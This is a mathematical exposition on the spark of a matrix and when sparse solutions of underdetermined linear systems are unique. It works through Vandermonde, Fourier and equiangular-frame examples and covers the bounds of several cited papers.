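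The third assumption is that the coefficients can be any real numbers, and only the converse depends on it. Restricting the coefficients can only remove candidate solutions, so a solution that was unique remains unique. But the two vectors produced by the split may violate the restriction, so uniqueness can extend beyond the half-spark bound. Suppose each coefficient in the example dictionary must be 0 or 1. The difference of two such vectors has entries of only −1, 0 or 1, and no nonzero multiple of (1, −4, 6, −4, 1) has this form. All 32 coefficient vectors therefore have different images, including those with three or more nonzero entries.

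The same proof also works for complex numbers and for arithmetic modulo 2. In the modulo 2 case, the theorem implies that the Hamming code of length 7 can correct one error, because its parity-check matrix has spark 3 and 1 is less than 3/2.

### Finding the solution

The theorem can certify a candidate solution but does not give a way to find one. De Castro and Gribonval show why the search is hard in general by relating it to an NP-complete problem, exact cover by 3-sets. Given m items and a list of triples of those items, the problem is to decide whether some of the triples together contain each item exactly once.

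This problem can be written as a linear system with one row for each item and one column for each triple, where each column has ones in the rows of its three items and zeros elsewhere. Let y be the all-ones vector. An exact cover gives a solution with m/3 nonzero coefficients, all equal to 1. Every solution needs at least m/3 columns, because its columns must together cover all m rows and each covers only three. Conversely, if a solution uses exactly m/3 columns, no two of them share a row, so every coefficient is 1 and the triples form an exact cover. A fast method that always found the sparsest solution would therefore also solve exact cover by 3-sets.

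Some dictionaries have enough structure to avoid the search. In the example, the entries of y are the sum of the coefficients and the sums of the coefficients times t, t² and t³. Suppose that two columns are active, and let p(t) = t² + bt + c be the polynomial that is zero at their two values of t. Weighting p(t) and t·p(t) by the coefficients and summing gives zero both times:

40 + 16b + 8c = 0 and 112 + 40b + 16c = 0.

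The solution is b = −4 and c = 3, so p(t) = (t − 1)(t − 3) and the active columns are a1 and a3. The first two entries of y then give both coefficients as 4. This is Prony's method, which dates from 1795. It finds the support without trying pairs of columns, but it requires each column to be a list of powers of a single number.

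## What values the spark can take

A dictionary with d rows has a spark of at most d + 1, because setting a linear combination of d + 1 columns equal to zero gives d equations in d + 1 unknowns, which always have a nonzero solution.

Every whole number from 1 to d + 1 occurs as a spark. For example, adding a column with s − 1 nonzero entries to the d unit vectors gives spark s, as in Elad's matrix, where s is 3. The number of rows and columns therefore limits the spark but does not determine it. Unstructured columns almost always have the maximum spark, d + 1, and low values come from particular relations among the columns.

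A dictionary with d rows has full spark exactly when every set of d columns has a nonzero determinant. With 10 rows and 100 columns, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ such sets. Alexeev, Cahill and Mixon (2011), in *Full Spark Frames*, prove that deciding whether a given matrix has full spark is hard for NP under randomized reductions, so an efficient test almost certainly does not exist. Constructions that are proven to give full spark are therefore useful.

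### Random columns

If the entries of A are independent draws from a continuous distribution, such as the normal distribution, then A has full spark with probability one.

The determinant of a set of d columns is a polynomial in their d² entries, and it is not the zero polynomial because it equals 1 when the columns form the identity matrix. A polynomial that is not identically zero can vanish only on a set of measure zero, just as a curve in the plane has no area. *The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function* (Mityagin, 2015) gives a short proof for the wider class of real analytic functions. The determinant is therefore zero with probability zero. Since there are only finitely many sets of d columns, the probability that any of their determinants is zero is also zero.

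The same result has a geometric explanation. In three dimensions, any two independent columns span a plane through the origin. A new column preserves full spark if it lies on none of the planes spanned by pairs of existing columns. Finitely many planes cannot fill the space, so such a column always exists, and a random column lies on none of them with probability one.

The result requires a continuous distribution. If each entry is instead 1 or −1 with equal probability, two columns with four entries have a 1/8 chance of being equal or opposite, which makes the spark 2. The result also does not rule out dependences among the features a trained network learns, because their directions are not drawn at random.

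Full spark is also common among dictionaries with some structure, such as Parseval frames, whose rows are orthogonal and have length 1. Alexeev and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small change can give any such frame full spark while keeping it a Parseval frame.

### Columns of powers

The dictionary with columns a0 to a4 belongs to a family that has full spark by construction. A Vandermonde matrix has columns of the form (1, t, t², …, tᵈ⁻¹), with one number t for each column. The determinant of the columns for t₁, …, t_d is the product of all the differences between these numbers:

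det = ∏ (tⱼ − tᵢ), taken over all pairs i < j.

Both sides of this formula are polynomials in the numbers tᵢ. The determinant is zero whenever two of the numbers are equal, because two columns are then the same, so it is divisible by every difference tⱼ − tᵢ. The product of these differences has the same degree as the determinant, d(d − 1)/2, so the two can differ only by a constant factor. The term t₂t₃²⋯t_dᵈ⁻¹ has coefficient 1 in both, so this factor is 1.

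For the columns a0, a1, a3 and a4, the numbers are 0, 1, 3 and 4, and the determinant is

(1 − 0)(3 − 0)(4 − 0)(3 − 1)(4 − 1)(4 − 3) = 72.

The product is nonzero whenever the numbers are all different, so any Vandermonde dictionary with distinct values of t has full spark.

The number of columns n can be as large as one likes, because there are infinitely many real numbers t to choose from. For example, the dictionary with the million columns (1, t, t², t³)ᵀ for t = 0, 1, …, 999,999 has four rows and spark 5. If the four entries of the right-hand side are known exactly and some combination of one or two columns produces them, no other combination of at most two columns does.

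In *Performance Bounds on Sparse Representations Using Redundant Frames*, Akçakaya and Tarokh relate Vandermonde dictionaries to Reed–Solomon codes, a family of error-correcting codes. The decoding methods for these codes also work for Vandermonde dictionaries and find any solution with at most d/2 nonzero entries in a number of steps proportional to d².

Ordinary Reed–Solomon codes work over a finite field, which limits the number of values of t and hence the number of columns, whereas the real numbers impose no such limit. Modulo 2, for example, the only nonzero columns with two entries are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so a binary dictionary with two rows and spark 3 can have at most three columns.

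### Rows of a Fourier matrix

The n × n Fourier matrix has the entry ωʲᵗ in row j and column t, where j and t run from 0 to n − 1 and ω = e^(−2πi/n). Its first d rows form a Vandermonde matrix built from the n powers 1, ω, …, ωⁿ⁻¹. These powers are evenly spaced points on the unit circle, so they are all different and the d rows have full spark. Any other d consecutive rows do too, because moving down one row multiplies each column by a nonzero number.

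Rows that are not consecutive can fail. For n = 4 the Fourier matrix is

| Row | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −i | −1 | i |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | i | −1 | −i |

Keeping only rows 0 and 2 gives the columns (1, 1), (1, −1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Columns 0 and 2 are equal, so the spark is 2. Keeping rows 0 and 1 instead gives a spark of 3.

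This cannot happen when n is prime. Chebotarëv proved in 1926 that every square submatrix of a Fourier matrix of prime size is invertible, so any choice of d rows has full spark. Tao, in *An uncertainty principle for cyclic groups of prime order*, gives a proof that treats the determinant as a polynomial, as in the Vandermonde case. It goes as follows for a prime size p:

1. Choose m rows and m columns. The chosen columns correspond to m different powers of ω, called z₁, …, z_m here, and the determinant is a polynomial in them with integer coefficients.
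2. This polynomial is zero whenever two of the z's are equal. It is therefore the product of all their differences and another polynomial P, which also has integer coefficients. The differences are nonzero, so the determinant can be zero only if P is.
3. If P is zero at these powers of ω, then P(1, …, 1) must be a multiple of p. The reason is that any integer polynomial with ω as a root is divisible by 1 + z + … + zᵖ⁻¹, which equals p at z = 1.
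4. Up to sign, P(1, …, 1) times 1!·2!⋯(m − 1)! equals the product of the differences between the chosen row numbers. These differences are nonzero and smaller than p in size, so p divides none of them. Since p is prime, it does not divide their product either, and P(1, …, 1) is not a multiple of p.

Rows 0 and 2 show where the argument fails when n is composite. Their determinant is z₂² − z₁² = (z₂ − z₁)(z₂ + z₁), so P = z₁ + z₂. For n = 4, P is zero for the columns with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1. For n = 5, P is never zero, because no two fifth roots of unity are negatives of each other.

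When n is a power of a prime, Alexeev and colleagues characterise exactly which sets of rows give full spark. For every divisor of n, the row numbers must be spread as evenly as possible over the possible remainders on division by that divisor. Rows 0 and 2 fail this test for n = 4 because both are even. Rows 0, 1 and 4 fail it for n = 8 because 0 and 4 leave the same remainder on division by 4 while two other remainders do not occur, although the rows are spread evenly enough between even and odd numbers.

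Because Fourier matrices are complex and activations are real, *Real and finite field versions of Chebotarev's theorem* (2025) also considers sines and cosines, and notes a variant of the theorem for the discrete cosine transform. Invertibility also doesn't guarantee robustness to noise. *Prime multipliers of order ten* (2026) cites a result by Barnett that even invertible blocks of a Fourier matrix can be exponentially ill-conditioned.

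### Spikes and sinusoids

Joining two orthonormal bases can produce a dictionary with a small spark. Let F be the d × d Fourier matrix divided by √d, so that its columns have length 1, and let A = [I, F], where I is the d × d identity matrix. The columns of I are spikes, with a single nonzero entry, and the columns of F are sinusoids. Each matrix has orthonormal columns, so any linearly dependent set of columns of A must include columns from both.

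For d = 64, the spark is 16. An upper bound comes from a comb, a signal with the value 1 at the eight positions 0, 8, 16, …, 56 and 0 everywhere else. It is the sum of eight spikes. It is also the sum of the eight sinusoids with frequencies 0, 8, 16, …, 56, whose value at position t is

(1/8)(1 + ω⁸ᵗ + ω¹⁶ᵗ + … + ω⁵⁶ᵗ).

If t is a multiple of 8, every term in the brackets is 1, because ω⁶⁴ = 1, and the value is 8/8 = 1. For any other t, the terms are evenly spaced around the unit circle and sum to zero. Subtracting the eight sinusoids from the eight spikes therefore gives zero, so these 16 columns are linearly dependent.

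No smaller set of columns is linearly dependent. In every nonzero null vector, spikes cancel a nonzero combination of sinusoids. Suppose that the combination uses m sinusoids. Any m consecutive entries of the resulting signal come from m consecutive rows of F, restricted to m columns. This block is invertible by the Vandermonde formula, so the m entries cannot all be zero. Each nonzero entry is therefore followed by at most m − 1 zeros, counting position 0 as the one after position 63. The signal thus has at least 64/m nonzero entries, and each takes one spike to cancel. The dependence uses at least m + 64/m columns in total, which is smallest at m = 8, where it equals 16. Chi (2018) gives a similar argument in the lecture slides *Sparse Representations* and credits Donoho and Stark (1989) with the underlying inequality, which states that the number of nonzero entries in a signal of length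 d times the number in its Fourier transform is at least d.

With a spark of 16, the half-spark bound guarantees uniqueness only up to k = 7, whereas a full spark of 65 would guarantee it up to k = 32. Uniqueness fails for the comb at k = 8, because eight spikes and eight sinusoids can produce the same 64 numbers.

The same thing happens with real columns. For d = 4, a Hadamard basis, whose entries differ only in sign, contains the columns ½(1, 1, 1, 1) and ½(1, 1, −1, −1). Their sum is (1, 1, 0, 0) = e1 + e2, so the identity matrix joined to this basis has spark at most 4. Elad and Bruckstein's bound for two orthonormal bases shows that the spark is exactly 4.

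### Prime dimensions

The comb exists because 64 has suitable divisors. If d is prime, the only evenly spaced combs are a single spike and a signal that is nonzero everywhere. Tao proves that a nonzero signal of prime length d and its Fourier transform have at least d + 1 nonzero entries in total. András Biró and Roy Meshulam found the inequality independently.

The inequality follows from Chebotarëv's theorem. Suppose a signal has m nonzero entries and its transform has at most p − m. The transform is then zero in at least m positions. Choosing m of those positions as rows and the signal's m nonzero positions as columns gives an m × m block of the Fourier matrix that sends a nonzero vector to zero. This is impossible, because every such block is invertible by the theorem.

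For d = 61, every nonzero null vector of [I, F] consists of the coefficients of some sinusoids and, up to sign, the signal they add up to. Together these have at least 62 nonzero entries, so the spark is at least 62. It cannot exceed d + 1 = 62, so it is exactly 62. The guarantee requires k < 31, so it holds up to k = 30, the largest value possible for any dictionary with 61 rows.

| d | Smallest comb relation | Spark of [I, F] | Largest guaranteed k |
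|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 spikes and 10 sinusoids | 16 | 7 |
| 61 | None below the ceiling | 62 | 30 |
| 63 | 7 spikes and 9 sinusoids | 16 | 7 |
| 64 | 8 spikes and 8 sinusoids | 16 | 7 |

The values for 60 and 63 follow from the same two calculations as for 64. A comb with 6 spikes in dimension 60, or 7 in dimension 63, gives a dependence among 16 columns, and no two whole numbers that add up to 15 have a product of 60 or more. Going from 60 dimensions to 61 therefore raises the guaranteed k from 7 to 30, and going on to 63 lowers it back to 7. *Chebotarev's theorem for groups of order pq and an uncertainty principle* (2024) generalises Chebotarëv's theorem and Tao's inequality beyond prime sizes.

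### Mutual coherence

The lower bound spark ≥ 1 + 1/μ, where μ is the mutual coherence, has a short proof. Scale the columns to length 1 and take a dependence among s of them. The inner product of this relation with the column that has the largest coefficient, c, shows that the other s − 1 terms must cancel c. Each contributes at most μ|c|, so (s − 1)μ ≥ 1. The bound is of limited use for large dictionaries because μ cannot be very small. According to the Welch bound,

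μ ≥ √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))),

which is at least 1/√(2d) once n is at least 2d. The coherence bound is then never more than 1 + √(2d), even if the spark is d + 1. For spikes and sinusoids with d = 61, it shows only that the spark is at least 9.

### Equiangular columns with a small spark

A dictionary whose columns are as far apart as possible does not always have the highest possible spark, which is d + 1 in the notation used here. The dictionaries that attain the Welch bound are the equiangular tight frames. Their columns have equal length and the same absolute cosine between every pair, and their rows are orthogonal and of equal length. Some of these frames have a spark below d + 1, although the survey by Bruckstein and colleagues, which calls them Grassmannian frames, gives d + 1 for all of them.

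Steiner equiangular tight frames are counterexamples. Mixon (2012), in *Sparse Signal Processing with Frame Theory*, constructs one with 6 rows and 16 columns. Start with four points and assign one row to each of the six pairs of points. Each point belongs to three pairs and receives four columns, which are nonzero only in the rows of those pairs. In these three rows, the four columns are

(1, 1, 1), (−1, 1, −1), (1, −1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1),

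all divided by √3 to give them length 1. Two columns of the same point have inner product −1/3. Columns of different points overlap only in the row for that pair of points, so their inner product is 1/3 or −1/3. Every pair of columns therefore has an absolute cosine of 1/3, which is exactly the Welch bound for d = 6 and n = 16.

The four columns of each point add up to zero, because they run from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners. The spark is therefore at most 4, and the coherence bound, 1 + 3, shows that it is exactly 4. The half-spark bound guarantees uniqueness only for k = 1, whereas full spark would be 7 and would guarantee it up to k = 3. Coherence compares columns two at a time, so it cannot detect that four columns add up to zero.

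The spark of a Steiner frame with d rows is at most 1 + √(2d), so it falls further below the maximum of d + 1 as d grows. Mixon lists a real Steiner frame with 99 rows and 540 columns in which every pair of columns has an absolute cosine of 1/11. Its spark is 12, which guarantees uniqueness only up to k = 5, whereas the maximum spark of 100 would guarantee it up to k = 49.

Fickus, Jasper and colleagues (2017), in *Equiangular tight frames that contain regular simplices*, show that an equiangular tight frame has a spark of exactly 1 + 1/μ, the lowest value its coherence permits, if and only if some of its columns form a regular simplex. A regular simplex generalises the triangle and the tetrahedron to any number of dimensions, and the vectors from its centre to its corners add up to zero. Every Steiner frame contains such columns. Fickus and colleagues call frames with this minimum spark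 the "worst of the best", because they combine the best possible coherence with the worst spark compatible with it.

Steiner frames can be useful despite their small spark. Alexeev and colleagues describe a method that takes the inner product of y with every column and selects the columns with the largest results. With a Steiner frame, this method often finds the active columns even when they are dependent, although y does not then determine their coefficients.

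Some equiangular tight frames have full spark. Alexeev and colleagues construct a family of them by choosing certain rows of a Fourier matrix of prime size, rescaling them and adding one unit vector. They use Chebotarëv's theorem to prove that the spark is d + 1. For the prime 13, this gives a frame with 7 rows, 14 columns and spark 8, which guarantees uniqueness up to k = 3. A Steiner frame with 7 rows and 28 columns also attains the Welch bound for its size, but its spark is 4, which guarantees uniqueness only up to k = 1.

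## How tight the half-spark bound is

The half-spark bound, k < spark(A)/2, cannot be loosened if uniqueness must hold for every k-sparse vector. Once k reaches spark(A)/2, a sparsest nonzero null vector of A can be split into two parts with at most k nonzero entries each, and one part and the negative of the other are then distinct k-sparse vectors with the same image. Even then, uniqueness may fail only on a few supports, or only for special coefficients.

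### One support at a time

Every vector with a given support S is the unique sparsest solution of its system exactly when each nonzero vector in the matrix's null space has fewer nonzero entries inside S than outside it.

To prove this, let x have support S of size k, and let z be a nonzero null vector with i nonzero entries inside S and o outside. Adding z to x cancels at most i entries of x and creates o new ones, so x + z has at least k − i + o nonzero entries. If i < o for every such z, this number is greater than k. Every other solution has the form x + z, so x is the unique sparsest solution.

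Suppose that some null vector z has i ≥ o. Let x equal −z at the i positions in S where z is nonzero, 1 at the remaining positions of S, and 0 outside S. Then x + z has k − i + o nonzero entries, which is at most k, so x + z is another solution at least as sparse as x.

The half-spark bound is a special case of the condition that every nonzero null vector has more nonzero entries outside S than inside it. If S has k elements and k is less than half the spark, every such vector has at most k nonzero entries inside S and more than k outside. The condition for ℓ1 minimisation has the same form, but it compares sums of absolute values instead of numbers of nonzero entries.

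Some supports pass this test far above the bound. Elad's matrix, with columns e1, e2, e3, e4 and f = e1 + e2, has spark 3, so the half-spark bound covers only k = 1. Its null vectors are the multiples of (1, 1, 0, 0, −1). A support that contains only one of e1, e2 and f has one entry of the null vector inside and two outside, so it passes. The combination ue1 + ve3 + we4 is therefore always the unique sparsest solution, although it uses three columns. Seven of the ten pairs of columns pass, and so do three of the ten triples. A support that contains both e1 and e2 fails for all coefficients, because

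ue1 + ve2 = (v − u)e2 + uf.

### Repeated columns

Duplicating a column lowers the spark to 2, and the half-spark bound then guarantees nothing, even for k = 1. Most sparse representations remain unique, however. For example, the dictionary with columns a0 to a4 has spark 5. If we add a copy of a0, any representation that uses a0 is no longer unique, because the copy can replace a0. But 4a1 + 4a3 is still the unique sparsest representation of (8, 16, 40, 112).

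The same is true in general if the dictionary has spark s before the duplication, k is less than s/2, and S contains neither of the twin columns. Given a null vector of the enlarged dictionary, we add the entries of the twins to get a vector for the original dictionary. If the result is zero, the null vector is nonzero only at the twins, which are outside S. Otherwise the result is a null vector of the original dictionary, so it has more than k nonzero entries outside S, and the null vector of the enlarged dictionary has at least as many there. In both cases S passes the test.

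Repeated columns matter even less when only the signal has to be recovered. In *Can we allow linear dependencies in the dictionary*, Giryes and Elad (2013) consider a signal Dα observed through a measurement matrix M. If all columns of D are copies of one vector, the coefficients α are ambiguous, but every sparsest solution gives the same signal. They replace the spark with the smallest number of columns of D that can be combined into a nonzero signal in the null space of M. If k is less than half this number, the signal is unique.

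They also tested ℓ1 minimisation on signals of length 1,000. Half of the dictionary's 2,000 columns were combinations of three others, so the spark was at most 4. The method almost always failed to find the coefficients but usually recovered the signal. Someone reading an activation already has the signal and wants the coefficients, so recovering the signal does not help them.

### Zhao's conditions

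A column that takes part in no linear dependence can extend the guarantee. Zhao (2012), in *New and Improved Conditions for Uniqueness of Sparsest Solutions*, counts the positions that are nonzero in every solution of Ax = y. If there are p of them, a solution with

k < (p + spark)/2

nonzero entries is the unique sparsest. The reason is that two k-sparse solutions share these p positions, so together they occupy at most 2k − p positions instead of 2k.

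Zhao's example has the columns (−1, 0, 0), (0, −1, 0), (−4, −1, −1), (2, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 0), and the right-hand side (2, ½, ½). The last two columns are parallel, so the spark is 2. Only the third column has a nonzero third entry, so every solution gives it the coefficient −½. Setting the other coefficients to zero solves the system. Since 1 is less than (1 + 2)/2, this is the unique sparsest solution. The half-spark bound cannot establish this because 1 is not less than 2/2.

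A stronger condition follows from the same idea. If a null vector were nonzero at one of the p positions, adding a suitable multiple of it to a solution would produce another solution with a zero there. All null vectors are therefore zero at these positions, so all solutions have the same entries there. These entries cancel in the difference between two solutions with at most k nonzero entries each, which leaves at most 2(k − p) nonzero entries. Uniqueness therefore holds whenever k < p + spark/2. For e1 + e3 + e4 in Elad's matrix, k is 3 and p is 2. The limit is 3.5, so this condition confirms uniqueness, while Zhao's limit of 2.5 is too low to do so.

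Neither version helps with a full-spark dictionary, because every column belongs to a dependence among d + 1 columns, so p is 0.

Zhao's other conditions improve the computable lower bounds on the spark, so they can approach the half-spark bound but not pass it. Let μ be the mutual coherence and μ₂ the next largest absolute cosine between two columns. If μ is less than 1 and no column attains it with more than one other column, Zhao's bound simplifies to

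spark ≥ 2 + (1 − μ)/μ₂.

The proof is the same as for the coherence bound, except that only one of the s − 1 cancelling columns can contribute a fraction μ and the others contribute at most μ₂ each, so μ + (s − 2)μ₂ ≥ 1. In a random 3 × 4 example, this raises the lower bound on the spark from 2.25 to 2.45. Because the spark is a whole number, both bounds imply only that it is at least 3, while its true value is 4.

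Multiplying A on the left by an invertible matrix W can improve the coherence bound further, because it preserves the spark but changes the cosines between columns. Zhao therefore looks for a W that makes the largest absolute cosine small. For the dictionary with columns a0 to a4, the best W makes the bound equal to the spark. Multiplying the five columns by 1, −4, 6, −4 and 1, the entries of the null vector, makes them add up to zero. The five vectors from the centre of a regular simplex in four dimensions to its corners also add up to zero, and in both sets every linear relation is a multiple of this one. Some invertible W therefore turns the scaled columns into these vectors. Their absolute cosines are all 1/4, so the coherence bound becomes 1 + 4 = 5, which raises the coherence guarantee from k = 1 to k = 2.

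Here W comes from the null vector, which already gives the spark. Zhao acknowledges that the best scaling is generally hard to find. Zhao also lets W depend on y, so the guarantee can vary with the right-hand side. In a 3 × 5 example, this raises the limit on k from 1.08 to 1.12, which still covers only k = 1.

### Almost every choice of coefficients

If k is less than spark − 1, then on every support of size k, all coefficient choices outside a set of measure zero give a unique sparsest solution. For a full-spark dictionary, this raises the limit on k from d/2 to d − 1. Lai, Li and Mondo prove the result in *Spark-Level Sparsity and the ℓ1 Tail Minimization* (2016) by comparing dimensions of subspaces. A shorter argument along the same lines follows.

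1. Let S be a support of size k. Its columns are independent, so their combinations fill a k-dimensional subspace V_S, and different coefficients on S give different points of V_S. A rival must therefore use a column outside S.
2. Let T be the support of a possible rival, with at most k positions. Since T is no larger than S and not contained in it, T lacks some column of S. This column and the columns of T number at most k + 1, which is less than the spark, so they are independent. The missing column is therefore not in V_T, the subspace that the columns of T span.
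3. V_S and V_T thus meet in a proper subspace of V_S, which has measure zero in V_S.
4. There are only finitely many possible sets T, so the exceptions together still have measure zero.

In the dictionary with spark 5, the theorem reaches k = 3. Take the combination ua0 + va2 + wa4 with nonzero coefficients. All solutions for this right-hand side have the form

(u + c, −4c, v + 6c, −4c, w + c).

For c ≠ 0, the second and fourth entries are nonzero. Another solution with at most three nonzero entries must therefore have at least two zeros among its first, third and fifth entries, which is possible only if two of the numbers u, v/6 and w are equal.

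| Coefficients | Rival |
|---|---|
| u = w | 4ua1 + (v − 6u)a2 + 4ua3 |
| v = 6u | 4ua1 + 4ua3 + (w − u)a4 |
| v = 6w | (u − w)a0 + 4wa1 + 4wa3 |

Each equation describes a plane in the three-dimensional space of coefficients. The three planes meet in the line through (1, 6, 1), where the rival uses only two columns. For all other nonzero coefficients, ua0 + va2 + wa4 is the unique sparsest solution.

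The planes have the dimension that a general formula predicts. In *The Sparsity Gap*, Tropp (2010) uses the fact that, for independent sets S and T,

dim(V_S ∩ V_T) = |S| + |T| − r,

where r is the rank of all the columns in S or T together. For {a0, a2, a4} and {a1, a2, a3}, this gives 3 + 3 − 4 = 2. It follows that almost every vector on S avoids T exactly when T has fewer than r columns, and this criterion can be applied to individual supports even when k is larger than the spark allows.

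The limit spark − 1 is sharp for a statement about all supports. Take a circuit with as many columns as the spark, and let S contain all of them but one. For any x on S, add the multiple of the circuit's null vector that cancels one entry of x. The new solution uses the omitted column and has no more nonzero entries than x, so no vector with support S is the unique sparsest. For example,

a0 + a1 + a2 + a3 = 5a1 − 5a2 + 5a3 − a4.

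The comb of eight spikes in 64 dimensions shows how much the coefficients can matter. When its eight coefficients are equal, eight sinusoids produce the same signal. Tropp proves that almost no signal on an independent set S has a representation on a disjoint set T unless

|S| + |T| > √|S|/μ.

Here |S| is 8 and μ is 1/8, so the right-hand side is about 22.6. Therefore, for almost every choice of coefficients on the same eight spikes, any representation without those spikes needs at least 15 columns.

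### Trials above half the spark

Experiments led Lai and colleagues to their theorem. They used a 64 × 128 matrix with random Gaussian entries, which has spark 65 with probability one. The half-spark bound therefore guarantees uniqueness for every k-sparse vector with k up to 32, and uniqueness holds for almost every k-sparse vector with k up to 63. They ran 1,000 trials at each sparsity level and counted a recovery as successful if its relative error was below 10⁻⁶.

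Lai and colleagues compared ordinary ℓ1 minimisation with tail minimisation. Tail minimisation starts from the ℓ1 solution and takes the positions of the k largest entries as a guess for the support. It then minimises the sum of absolute values outside this guess, updates the guess and repeats until the solution stops changing. They report practically complete recovery with tail minimisation at sparsity levels above 32, whereas ordinary ℓ1 minimisation failed far below 32.

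The trials show that an algorithm can find sparse vectors beyond the half-spark bound. A successful trial means only that the algorithm returned the vector that generated the data, so the theorem is needed to show that the vector is unique. The procedure also requires k to be known, and the 10⁻⁶ criterion makes sense only for essentially exact data.

For ℓ1 minimisation, failures above the bound are not rare exceptions. Lai and colleagues prove that if k lies between d/2 and d, some support has a whole pattern of signs for which the method fails, whatever the sizes of the coefficients. With ua0 + va2 + wa4, this happens when all three coefficients are positive. Moving a small distance c along the null vector gives

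(u − c, 4c, v − 6c, 4c, w − c),

and the sum of absolute values remains u + v + w. The ℓ1 solution is therefore not unique. The same happens when all three are negative, so ℓ1 minimisation fails for two of the eight sign patterns, while the sparsest solution is unique for almost every vector in them.

### Nonnegative coefficients

If coefficients cannot be negative, some rivals disappear. For u = v = w = 1, the tie is

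a0 + a2 + a4 = 4a1 − 5a2 + 4a3,

and nonnegativity rules out the right-hand side because of the coefficient −5. It does not rule out the tie between a0 + 6a2 + a4 and its sparser rival 4a1 + 4a3, where all coefficients are positive.

*Sparse Recovery With Integrality Constraints* (Lange, Pfetsch and colleagues, 2016) shows that different nonnegative k-sparse vectors always have different images if and only if no nonzero null vector has at most k positive and at most k negative entries. If such a null vector exists, its positive part and its sign-reversed negative part are two different nonnegative k-sparse vectors with the same image. Conversely, if two different nonnegative k-sparse vectors have the same image, their difference is a null vector that can be positive only where the first is nonzero and negative only where the second is, so it has at most k entries of each sign.

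The null vector (1, −4, 6, −4, 1) has three positive entries and two negative ones, so requiring nonnegative coefficients leaves the uniform guarantee for this dictionary at k = 2. The guarantee can be higher when the signs in the null vector are less balanced. The columns e1, e2, e3, e4 and (1, 1, 1, 1) also have spark 5, but their null vector (1, 1, 1, 1, −1) has four positive entries, so nonnegative vectors are unique up to k = 3. Adding an upper limit on the coefficients does not change the guarantee as long as they can take any real value between zero and the limit, because any tie can be scaled down to fit within it.

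Nonnegativity can even make a solution unique among all nonnegative solutions, sparse or not. Suppose u, v and w are positive in ua0 + va1 + wa2. The other two coefficients are zero, and the null vector has entries −4 and 1 at those positions, so adding any nonzero multiple of it makes one of them negative, and no other nonnegative solution exists. The same argument works for the six of the ten triples whose two unused positions have opposite signs in the null vector. *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System* (2010) proves a version for large random matrices of zeros and ones. For a fixed ratio of equations to unknowns, a nonnegative vector is with overwhelming probability the only nonnegative solution if at most a certain positive fraction of its entries are nonzero.

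### On/off and whole-number coefficients

If every coefficient is 0 or 1, a single dimension can encode any number of features. Let the dictionary be the row 1, 2, 4, 8, and so on. Any two of these numbers are linearly dependent, so the spark is 2 and the half-spark bound doesn't guarantee uniqueness for any nonzero solution. But with the coefficients restricted to 0 and 1, each sum determines its terms, as in binary notation. For example, 13 can only be 1 + 4 + 8.

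Lange and colleagues show that a matrix maps different 0/1 vectors with at most k ones to different images exactly when its null space contains no nonzero vector whose entries are all −1, 0 or 1, with at most k of each sign. They also generalise the binary code. For example, the row 1, 10, 100, … encodes whole-number coefficients from 0 to 9 as decimal digits.

This kind of encoding stores the information in the precision of y. With 30 on/off features, the largest column is 2²⁹ = 536,870,912, and an observer must measure a sum of up to about a billion to within one half. Lange and colleagues therefore describe the construction as only of theoretical interest.

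If the solution's entries must be whole numbers but can be arbitrarily large, the result depends on whether the dictionary's entries are rational. If they are, multiplying a rational null vector by a common denominator gives one with whole-number entries, so the restriction has no effect and uniqueness still requires at least 2k rows. With irrational entries, one row can be enough. For example, a combination of √2, √3 and √5 with whole-number coefficients is zero only if every coefficient is zero, so its value determines the coefficients. But different combinations can have nearly equal values. For instance, 49√2 is about 69.296 and 40√3 is about 69.282.

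Fukshansky, Needell and Sudakov (2018), in *An algebraic perspective on integer sparse recovery*, therefore require the dictionary to have bounded entries and to map different coefficient vectors to images at least a fixed distance apart. A full-spark dictionary with integer entries has this separation for k-sparse integer vectors with k ≤ d/2. The difference of two different vectors of this kind has a nonzero integer image, whose length is at least 1, so errors shorter than ½ cannot cause one to be mistaken for the other.

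The requirement on the entries limits the number of columns. Fukshansky and colleagues prove that a full-spark dictionary with d ≥ 3 rows and entries that are all −1, 0 or 1 has at most 4d − 3 columns, and that about 1.29d columns are possible when d is large. Whole-number coefficients protect against noise, but this construction keeps k at d/2 and n within a small multiple of d.

### When exceptions of measure zero matter

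Uniqueness for almost every choice of coefficients is persuasive only if the coefficients vary continuously and the data are exact. Discrete coefficients can lie on the exceptional planes with positive probability. If u, v and w are independent and equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, 118 of the 1,000 combinations satisfy u = w, v = 6u or v = 6w. If all active features have the same strength, u = w and uniqueness always fails in this example.

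An observer who knows which values are possible can exclude many rivals. Suppose that every inactive feature has coefficient 0 and every active one has a whole number from 1 to 10. Then 95 of the 118 combinations have no admissible rival, because any rival would need a negative coefficient or one above 10. The other 23 remain ambiguous. Discreteness therefore causes exceptions, but it also removes many of them if the observer uses it.

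Noise is a more serious problem, because it also creates ambiguity near the exceptional planes. The vector (−6, 11, −6, 1), whose entries are the coefficients of (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), is perpendicular to a1, a2 and a3, and its inner products with a0, a2 and a4 are −6, 0 and 6. Its length is √194, so the distance from ua0 + va2 + wa4 to the subspace spanned by a1, a2 and a3 is 6|u − w|/√194, or about 0.43|u − w|. An error of length 0.01 can therefore make the two supports indistinguishable whenever u and w differ by less than about 0.023. If u and w are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, this happens in nearly 5 per cent of cases, although exact equality has probability zero.

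The large number of rival supports worsens the problem. A dictionary with 128 columns has more than 10³⁰ supports of size 33. A finite union of measure-zero sets still has measure zero, but a union of that many thickened sets may cover much of the space, and the proof doesn't estimate how much. Stability bounds that hold for every k-sparse vector require 2k to be below the spark, so they don't apply above the half-spark bound.

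Uniqueness for almost every choice of coefficients explains why random tests with exact data can succeed with far more nonzero coefficients than the bound allows. It does not justify trusting a particular representation when the coefficients have repeated strengths or fixed ratios, or when y contains errors.

### Several vectors with the same support

Several measurements can remove the exceptions without any assumption about how the coefficients arise. Suppose that several vectors x₁, x₂, … have all their nonzero entries within the same k positions, and that the observer sees the images y₁, y₂, …. Let r be the rank of these images, the number of linearly independent vectors among them. The images determine all the coefficient vectors if

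k < (spark − 1 + r)/2.

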